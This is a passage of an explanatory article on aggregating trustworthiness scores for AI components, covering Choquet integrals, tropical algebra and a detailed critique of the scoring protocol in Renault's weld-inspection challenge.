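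However, the Choquet integral penalises uneven systems only if the capacity is set to do so. In a thesis on these methods, Rindone distinguishes *synergy*, where a group of criteria matters more than the sum of its members, from *redundancy*, where it matters less because the criteria overlap. If each attribute alone had a weight of 0.8, the uneven detector would score 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 and easily beat the balanced one. Redundancy suits accuracy and the F1 score, which largely count the same errors. Even with synergy, a high score on one attribute can partly compensate for a low score on another. With the weights of 0.3, a detector at (1, 0.1) scores 0.37, slightly more than one at (0.35, 0.35).

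The method also needs many more judgements. The six macro-attributes in the 2024 review by Awadid and colleagues have 64 subsets, and 62 of them need a weight (the weights of the empty and full sets are fixed). *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* uses a simpler version that allows interactions only between pairs. This would reduce the 62 weights to 21 coefficients, constrained so that the full set has weight 1. Nobody can judge all of these from experience, and in 2023 the team had not tried. Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as "work in progress" and gave no worked example.

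A simpler remedy is to keep the weighted sum and add a veto. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework unrelated to Confiance.ai for evaluating AI agents, computes a weighted sum of ten scores from 0 to 100. If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less, it caps the total at 30. Suppose nine scores are 90 and security, which has a weight of 0.08, is 10. The weighted sum is 83.6, and the cap lowers it to 30.

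The veto is easy to explain to a buyer, but it makes the overall score jump. With the other nine scores at 90, an agent with a security score of 30 gets 85.2 overall, and one with 29.9 gets 30. The cap also covers only three of the ten scores. An agent that scores 0 on instruction integrity, one of the two most heavily weighted modules, and 90 on everything else still gets 76.5.

### Aggregation with tropical algebra

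In November 2024 the programme kept the MCDA approach but proposed aggregation methods from tropical algebra (Mattioli, Gonzalez et al., 2024). The paper, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, illustrates the approach on machine learning with RUM, a methodology named after robustness, uncertainty and monitoring.

Tropical algebra redefines addition as taking the smaller of two numbers, and multiplication as ordinary addition. So the tropical sum of 3 and 5 is 3, and their tropical product is 8. Barbosa and Smarandache use "tropical" only for this version, also known as min-plus algebra, and call the version that takes the larger number "max-plus", but many mathematicians use "tropical" for both.

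The appeal for trust scores is easiest to see by translating a weighted sum into this algebra. The ordinary sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ becomes

min(w₁ + u₁, w₂ + u₂)

or the same expression with max. With both weights at zero, the result is simply the lowest or the highest utility. The two detectors from the earlier example (this is a general illustration of the algebra, not the calculation in the 2024 paper) then compare as follows:

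| Aggregation function | Uneven detector (0.9, 0.1) | Balanced detector (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Choquet integral, 0.3 for each attribute alone | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 |

For a safety case, the minimum is the natural choice at the top of the tree, because a high score cannot then offset a low one. The maximum lets one high score hide all the low ones, but it could make sense lower down, where two safeguards back each other up and one is enough.

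A weight in this algebra is an allowance for a lower value on one attribute. If explainability gets a weight of 0.3 and robustness 0, the min-plus score of the uneven detector is min(0.9, 0.4) = 0.4. With these weights, the team has agreed that explainability can be up to 0.3 below robustness before it lowers the score. As long as no weight is negative and at least one is zero, this function meets the three conditions on F.

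The drawback of using the minimum is that only improvements to the weakest attribute can raise the score. If engineers raised the balanced detector's robustness from 0.5 to 0.9, its score would stay at 0.5. One badly measured attribute can also determine the result.

Max-plus algebra had already been applied to trust, though to a different problem. *Extending Eigentrust with the Max-Plus Algebra* (Afanador, Oren and colleagues, 2019) extends Eigentrust, an algorithm that computes trust values by repeatedly applying the same matrix to a list of initial values. In some cases this gives uninformative results, and the max-plus version did better in tests. This shows that the algebra can be useful for computing trust values, but it is not evidence about how to weigh robustness against explainability.

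### Whether an overall score is justified

The main objection to this approach is that trustworthiness cannot be measured. Mattioli and colleagues agree that it cannot be measured in the strict sense used in metrology, but argue that each attribute can still be placed on a scale, which may be numerical, ordinal (ranked) or nominal (unordered categories).

That reply supports the individual indicators but not an overall score. Suppose two users rate the explanations of each detector as poor, fair, good or excellent. Detector A gets one "poor" and one "excellent", and detector B gets one "fair" and one "good". If the team codes the ratings as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both detectors average 2.5. If it codes them as 1, 2, 3 and 10, A averages 5.5 and B averages 2.5. With 1, 5, 6 and 7, A averages 4 and B averages 5.5. All three codings preserve the order of the ratings, which is the only information an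 ordinal scale contains. Taking the minimum or maximum avoids this problem because it needs only the order, but the team must still judge whether "fair" explainability is better or worse than a recall of 0.90.

In MACBETH, people supply the missing information. The resulting number expresses how satisfied a particular group would be with the system. This fits the programme's definition of trustworthiness, which refers to stakeholders' expectations, but it fits less well with the 2023 paper's statement that a trustworthiness metric can be an "objective, mathematical measure". Suppose a safety engineer gives robustness a weight of 0.8 and explainability 0.2, while an accident investigator does the reverse. The uneven detector scores 0.74 for the engineer and 0.26 for the investigator, and the balanced one scores 0.5 for both, so they disagree about which detector is more trustworthy even though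 they accept the same test results. An overall score is therefore defensible as a summary for a named group of stakeholders, provided that the group publishes its utilities and weights, but not as a property of the detector alone.

The score also needs a margin of error. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026), which deals with a different composite score, recommends reporting the correlations among the components too. If two utilities each have a standard error of 0.05 and their errors are independent, their average has a 95% interval of about ±0.07. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when both tests use the same images, the interval grows to about ±0.09. These intervals cover only errors in the tests, and the choice of weights can change the score much more, as the engineer and the investigator show.

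Outside the programme, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, a paper for a European workshop in October 2025, that trust cannot be reduced to a single quantifiable property of a system. Part of their case concerns trust in the full moral sense. People may be disappointed in a bridge that collapses, but they can feel betrayed only by those who built it. An AI system also has no will and cannot answer for what it does, so they think people should speak of relying on the system and keep "trust" for its designers, developers and deployers. Confiance.ai can accept most of this, since it separates trustworthiness from trust and its attributes mostly describe reliability.

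They also note that metrics can be partly incompatible, for instance when more robustness reduces accuracy, so choosing metrics involves a value judgement. MCDA does not remove that judgement, but it makes it explicit. Their emphasis on people who can answer for failures is hard to fit into a tree that treats accountability as one attribute among many, because under a weighted sum a high enough accuracy would make up for having nobody to hold responsible. Accountability makes more sense as a precondition that a system must meet before anyone computes a score.

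The assessment also depends on who supplies the judgements. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude from their review of AI ethics research that trustworthiness is a contested concept, "shaped by those with the power to define it". Their evidence for a bias towards technical attributes is weaker than it looks, because they selected 43 papers that concretely measure or model trustworthiness and left out purely theoretical work, which probably gives social questions more room. But their point about power applies directly to MCDA, in which the people who answer the questions determine the weights. The 2023 paper lists AI scientists, safety engineers, certification auditors and end users as examples of stakeholders. For a pedestrian detector, the end user is the driver, so the list does not include pedestrians.

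## Scoring a weld inspection system, and the revisions since (2025–2026)

In 2025 Confiance.ai's successors published a trust score with its weights specified. The European Trustworthy AI Association runs open competitions in which an industrial sponsor supplies the data and chooses the attributes and metrics behind the score. One competition used Renault's weld inspection problem, on which Kaakai and Raffi had tested their monitor. IRT SystemX organised it with Renault's support and announced prizes totalling €8,000 in *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025).

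### The task and its costs

Cameras on the production line photograph the welds on a car body. A human operator currently inspects every weld, for legal reasons related to safety. The AI component is meant to reduce that work by labelling each photo OK, KO (defective) or UNKNOWN, so that the operator checks only those labelled KO or UNKNOWN.

The original contest page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, describes 22,851 images of three types of weld seam, of which 500 (2.2%) show a defect. The current page, the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, describes about 114,000 images of 12 seam types, of which 1.4% show a defect. Experts and operators labelled the images, so a perfect score means complete agreement with their labels. Yet the current page lists inconsistent human inspection as one reason for automating the job.

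Both pages give the same operational design domain (ODD). Brightness is between 60 and 140 "lumens", blur can vary, the seam can be rotated by up to 10° either way, and the part can be displaced by up to 5 mm (about 100 pixels). For any image outside these limits, the component should output UNKNOWN.

The scoring rules are in the organisers' *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*. They give each answer a cost:

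| True state | Answer KO | Answer OK | Answer UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Normal | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

The protocol assigns a cost of 3,000 to a missed defect, 100 times the cost of a false alarm, and 0.4 to a correct OK. It also weights the three original seams by how critical they are (0.2, 0.4 and 0.4). Without those weights, and with 1.4% of welds defective, a component that always answers OK is right 98.6% of the time but has an average cost of 0.014 × 3,000 + 0.986 × 0.4 = 42.4 per image. The average cost is 29.9 for always answering KO, 20.3 for always answering UNKNOWN, and 0.8 for perfect answers.

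The same table shows how sure a component should be before it approves a weld. If p is the probability of a defect, the expected costs are:

- OK: 0.4 + 2,999.6p
- UNKNOWN: 20 + 21p
- KO: 30 − 3.6p

OK is the cheapest answer only when p is below about 0.66%, and KO only when p is above about 41%. Between those values, the component should ask the operator.

### The six Trust-KPIs

The organisers treat the component as a black box and score only its outputs. According to *How to build your AI component*, these are an answer and, optionally, a probability for each of the three possible answers and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. An OOD input is unlike the data the model was built for, so nobody should rely on the model's output for it. The organisers use the component's outputs to compute a *Trust-KPI* between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes.

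| Attribute | Weight | Test images | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | A representative 20% of the data | Cheap errors, accurate classification, speed |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Blurred, brightened, darkened, rotated and shifted copies | Accuracy that lasts as the changes grow |
| OOD monitoring | 0.20 | Normal images mixed with unusable ones | OOD scores that separate the two |
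| Uncertainty | 0.15 | The same 20% as for performance | Probabilities that are reliable and reduce costs |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | Seam types left out of training | Cheap errors, accurate classification |
| Drift | 0.05 | A sequence of images that gradually gets worse | Cheap errors, and an alert when images become unusable |

The performance KPI is

I_perf = (0.4 × e^(−OP) + 0.6 × ML) / (1 + 12 × ln(1 + t))

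Here OP is the cost of the answers, ML is a standard accuracy metric, and t is the time within which the component handles 95% of the images. The organisers explain in their *FAQ* that they use 95% so that random hardware delays don't count against anyone. The time limit is 1/12 of a second per image. A component exactly at that limit breaks no rule, but if t is in seconds, the formula cuts its performance KPI almost in half, to at most 0.51 before any rescaling.

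The organisers also cannot have used exactly the printed formula. Even perfect answers have a cost, so e^(−OP) is always below 1, yet their perfect reference solution scores 100.

For ML, the organisers first used precision, the share of KO answers that are correct. Precision ignores missed defects, so a component that flagged one obviously broken weld and approved the other 499 defective ones would have a precision of 1. On 13 June 2025 they switched to the F1 score, which also takes recall into account, for both performance and robustness. This was a clear improvement, but it came after the development phase began on 14 April, the deadline for adjusting the score formula under IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions*. Another clause, however, let the organisers modify the rules in general.

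#### Robustness and the stated domain

To score robustness, the organisers alter the images in steps, compute the accuracy metric at each step and take the area under the resulting curve. Blur and brightness each have a weight of 0.3 in the KPI, and rotation and displacement each have a weight of 0.2.

The tests don't match the ODD. They rotate images by up to 30°, three times the ODD's limit. Under the contest rules, a component should answer UNKNOWN at 20°, but that answer doesn't identify the defect in a defective weld, so following the rules can lower the component's robustness score. The displacement tests, by contrast, stop at 20 pixels in each direction, so a component could do well and still fail when a part is 60 pixels out of place, which is well within the ODD. The limit is the same for both image resolutions, although a pixel covers twice the distance in the smaller images.

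The organisers stop changing the blur or brightness when a person can no longer see the weld. This limit is sensible for a system that assists an operator, but it means the test does not use the published range of 60 to 140, and another laboratory might set a different limit.

#### OOD monitoring and drift

The OOD test uses real photos that are very blurred, badly lit or obstructed, which count for 0.7 of the KPI, and artificially damaged photos, which count for 0.3. It measures the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

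The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The contest instructions define an image as OOD when its score reaches 1, but the organisers say in the FAQ that the evaluation doesn't really use this threshold. A component that gave normal images scores of 5 and OOD images scores of 7 would get a perfect AUROC, but in a factory using the threshold it would reject every image. The organisers also chose test images that people would find unambiguous. The KPI therefore shows whether a component detects a ruined photo, but gives little information about how it handles a rather dark one, which might also make an operator hesitate.

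The drift test adds increasingly strong disturbances to a normal sequence of images, and people label the last segments as out-of-distribution (OOD). Half of the KPI depends on the cost of the answers and half on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). In June the organisers lengthened the sequence because defective welds had dominated it and biased the scores.

#### Uncertainty

The uncertainty KPI multiplies two quantities. The first is how much the component would save if the cost depended on its probabilities and not just its final answer. For example, a component might answer OK for a defective weld, with probabilities of 0.3 for KO, 0.6 for OK and 0.1 for UNKNOWN. That answer costs 3,000, but weighting the three possible costs by their probabilities gives 0.3 × 26.4 + 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 41 = 1,812. The saving of 1,188 is 40% of the gap between the cost of this answer and that of a perfect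 one. The protocol prints the subtraction in the wrong order, which would turn this gain into −0.40. The ratio is also undefined for a component whose answers are all perfect, because the gap is zero.

The second quantity is a penalty for poor calibration, which the organisers compute separately for defective and normal welds because defects are rare. The protocol's text weights defective welds at 0.8 and normal ones at 0.2, but the formula below it reverses these weights. With a calibration error of 0.30 on defective welds and 0.02 on normal ones, the uncertainty KPI is multiplied by 0.51 using the text's weights and by 0.85 using the formula's. The text's weights make more sense for a safety product, since the formula's weights largely hide poor calibration on defective welds.

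#### The missing criterion

Both the original and the current page list explainability among the criteria. Operators want to know where in the photo the defect is so they can check it faster. But none of the six KPIs covers this, so a team would gain no points for locating defects well. The component's specified output also has no field for a location.

### From six scores to one

Before adding the KPIs together, the organisers rescale each one with three straight-line segments. They chose the segments so that, for most attributes, a poor solution scores around 10 out of 100 and a good one around 90. The protocol's text gives no values for the points where the segments meet. If, for example, a raw 0.4 became 0.1 and a raw 0.9 stayed at 0.9, a raw 0.65 would become 0.5. Stretching the middle of the range makes ordinary solutions easier to tell apart, but the same gain in a raw KPI then adds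 more to the score there than at either end.

The final score is the weighted sum

score = 0.30 I_perf + 0.25 I_rob + 0.20 I_ood + 0.15 I_U + 0.05 I_gen + 0.05 I_drift

The organisers checked it on artificial solutions:

| Reference solution | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 |
| 0.5–1% classification errors, 1% OOD errors | about 95–99 |
| 2.5–5% classification errors, 5% OOD errors | about 90 |
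| Always UNKNOWN | about 10 |
| Always OK, always KO, or random | very low |

The organisers also compared two fictional components with the same performance and generalisation. Only one had mechanisms for uncertainty, robustness, OOD monitoring and drift, and it scored higher on all four. Since the organisers wrote the outputs of both by hand, this confirms that the formula rewards such mechanisms as intended, but it is not evidence that they work in a factory.

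As with any weighted average, high KPIs can hide a low one in the sum. A component with an OOD KPI of 0 and every other KPI at 1 still scores 0.80. In practice the loss before rescaling would be smaller, because a component that gave every image the same OOD score would have an AUROC of 0.5, not 0.

A more serious problem is that the cost table has little effect on the result. Before rescaling, cost determines 0.4 of the performance and generalisation KPIs and half of the drift KPI, which together make up 0.165 of the final score. Cost also enters the uncertainty KPI, but only as a relative saving. The F1 score, which accounts for much of the rest, treats a missed defect and a false alarm as equally bad.

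According to the Foundation's page, the component must never classify a defective weld as OK, yet a solution with 3% errors scores about 90. If the error rate were the same for normal and defective welds, 42 of the 1,400 defective welds in every 100,000 would pass. Applying a limit on missed defects before computing the score would fit this requirement better than relying on an average.

### Results and outside use

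The association reported in November 2025 that the trust score had risen from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. In the organisers' reference table, 85 is slightly below a "good" solution. The association's summary does not name any winners or break the score down by the six attributes, so readers cannot tell whether the best component was weak on missed defects or only on, say, drift.

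The organisers changed the metrics and the scale in June, so part of the rise in scores may come from the new scale unless they rescored the earlier entries. Participants could also submit up to five times a day and see their score, which allowed them to tune their components to the test.

Outside researchers have since used the images and the cost table. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, which Chen and Zeng presented at a 2026 European conference on machine health monitoring, compares two ways of training an image-recognition network. The network found 50% of the defects when every training image counted equally and 91% when defective welds counted for more.

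They then compared several rules for turning the networks' probabilities into answers. One picks the more probable of OK and KO, and another picks the answer with the lowest expected cost. A third, conformal prediction, uses held-out examples to determine which answers are plausible, and returns UNKNOWN unless exactly one is. Their own method sets separate plausibility thresholds for normal and defective welds, and uses expected cost when the result is unclear.

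| Rule | Cost per image, weighted network | Cost per image, plain network |
|---|---|---|
| More probable label | 7.49 | 33.85 |
| Lowest expected cost | 9.15 | 9.44 |
| Conformal prediction | 5.28 | 7.98 |
| Chen and Zeng's method | 5.89 | 9.21 |

Always answering UNKNOWN would cost about 20.5 on the paper's test set, so the plain network with the simplest rule is worse than no network. The paper's method does not have the lowest cost under the official cost settings, but it has an advantage when human review is ten times as expensive. With the weighted network, it then costs 6.49 per image, compared with 17.12 for conformal prediction.

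Chen and Zeng also tried temperature scaling, a standard way to recalibrate all of a network's probabilities with a single number. It raised the cost of the lowest-expected-cost rule by an average of 0.625 per image over eight scenarios. They suggest that the adjustment mostly fits the normal welds, which outnumber defective ones by 45 to 1, and distorts the probabilities for defects. If so, it matters a good deal which of the protocol's two sets of calibration weights is right.

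However, these differences correspond to very few welds. The test set has 4,552 images and only 100 defects, so missing one more defect adds about 0.65 to the average cost. At the official costs, the gap between conformal prediction and their method is less than one missed defect for the weighted network and about two for the plain one. They repeated each comparison 100 times, but with the same trained networks and test images, so the repetitions do not show how the results would vary with new welds. The contest's organisers have the same problem if their 20% test split also contains only about 100 defects.

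### RUM and the component as a unit

Robustness, uncertainty and monitoring (RUM) together account for 0.60 of the weld score. Mattioli and colleagues used RUM in November 2024 as an example of attributes to combine. A year later it had become a framework of its own. In *Introducing RUM*, Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025) extend it to the specification, development, operation and updating of an AI component, and argue that engineers should assess the component as an indivisible unit.

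Separate scores for a weld inspection system's classifier and monitor would not reveal how many defects get past both. If a photo of a defective weld is so dark that the classifier labels the weld OK, a test of the classifier alone records a missed defect, at a cost of 3,000. But if a monitor in the same component detects the darkness and changes the answer to UNKNOWN, the operator checks the weld and the cost is 41. A monitor can also make the component perform worse than its classifier, for example by rejecting half of a good classifier's correct answers.

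The contest already followed part of this idea by scoring only the component's outputs, but it then averaged six KPIs. Gonzalez and colleagues instead propose a set of new trust metrics, many of them "non-aggregative". They also announce "AI Blueprints" to support monitoring in operation, use with a human in the loop, and maintenance over time. Their paper introduces a series of articles, so it is best read as a plan. The programme's successors haven't necessarily given up overall scores, since the association was promoting the contest's aggregate score in the same month.

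### Thales's documents of 2026

Thales published two accounts of trustworthy AI in 2026, and only the first keeps the earlier method. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, from January, with Mattioli as first author, keeps the programme's attributes, KPIs and aggregation, along with the caveat that nobody can strictly measure trustworthiness. It also stresses that the right attributes depend on the application, so an aircraft system may need different ones from a car.

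The engineering process in the January paper relies less on a total score. Engineers turn properties such as stability, generalisation, robustness and reproducibility into requirements on the model, each with its own metric and criterion for success. For weld inspection, they could set a separate limit on missed defects that no other result could offset. The authors also expect checks during operation to play a larger role, because design-time tests cannot cover every situation. In defence, for instance, an enemy may camouflage its tanks overnight, and repeating the whole development process for each model update would take too long. A trust score has the same weakness as design-time tests, since it applies only to the version of the model that the engineers tested.

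Thales' *Trustworthy AI*, from June, has different authors and a wider audience, including lawyers and senior managers. It organises 23 principles under four pillars: validity and safety, security, transparency and explainability, and responsibility. The pillars are close to the four system properties in the September 2022 paper by Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues. Robustness is now part of security, and fairness is part of validity.

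The June document covers the European expert group's requirements more fully than the 2024 review did. It defines accountability as having to show how a decision was made, and it includes sustainable development and "frugality" (reducing the energy and materials a system needs). But it gives no KPI, test or threshold for any of the 23 principles. It describes Confiance.ai as part of the company's research history and does not use the programme's indicators.
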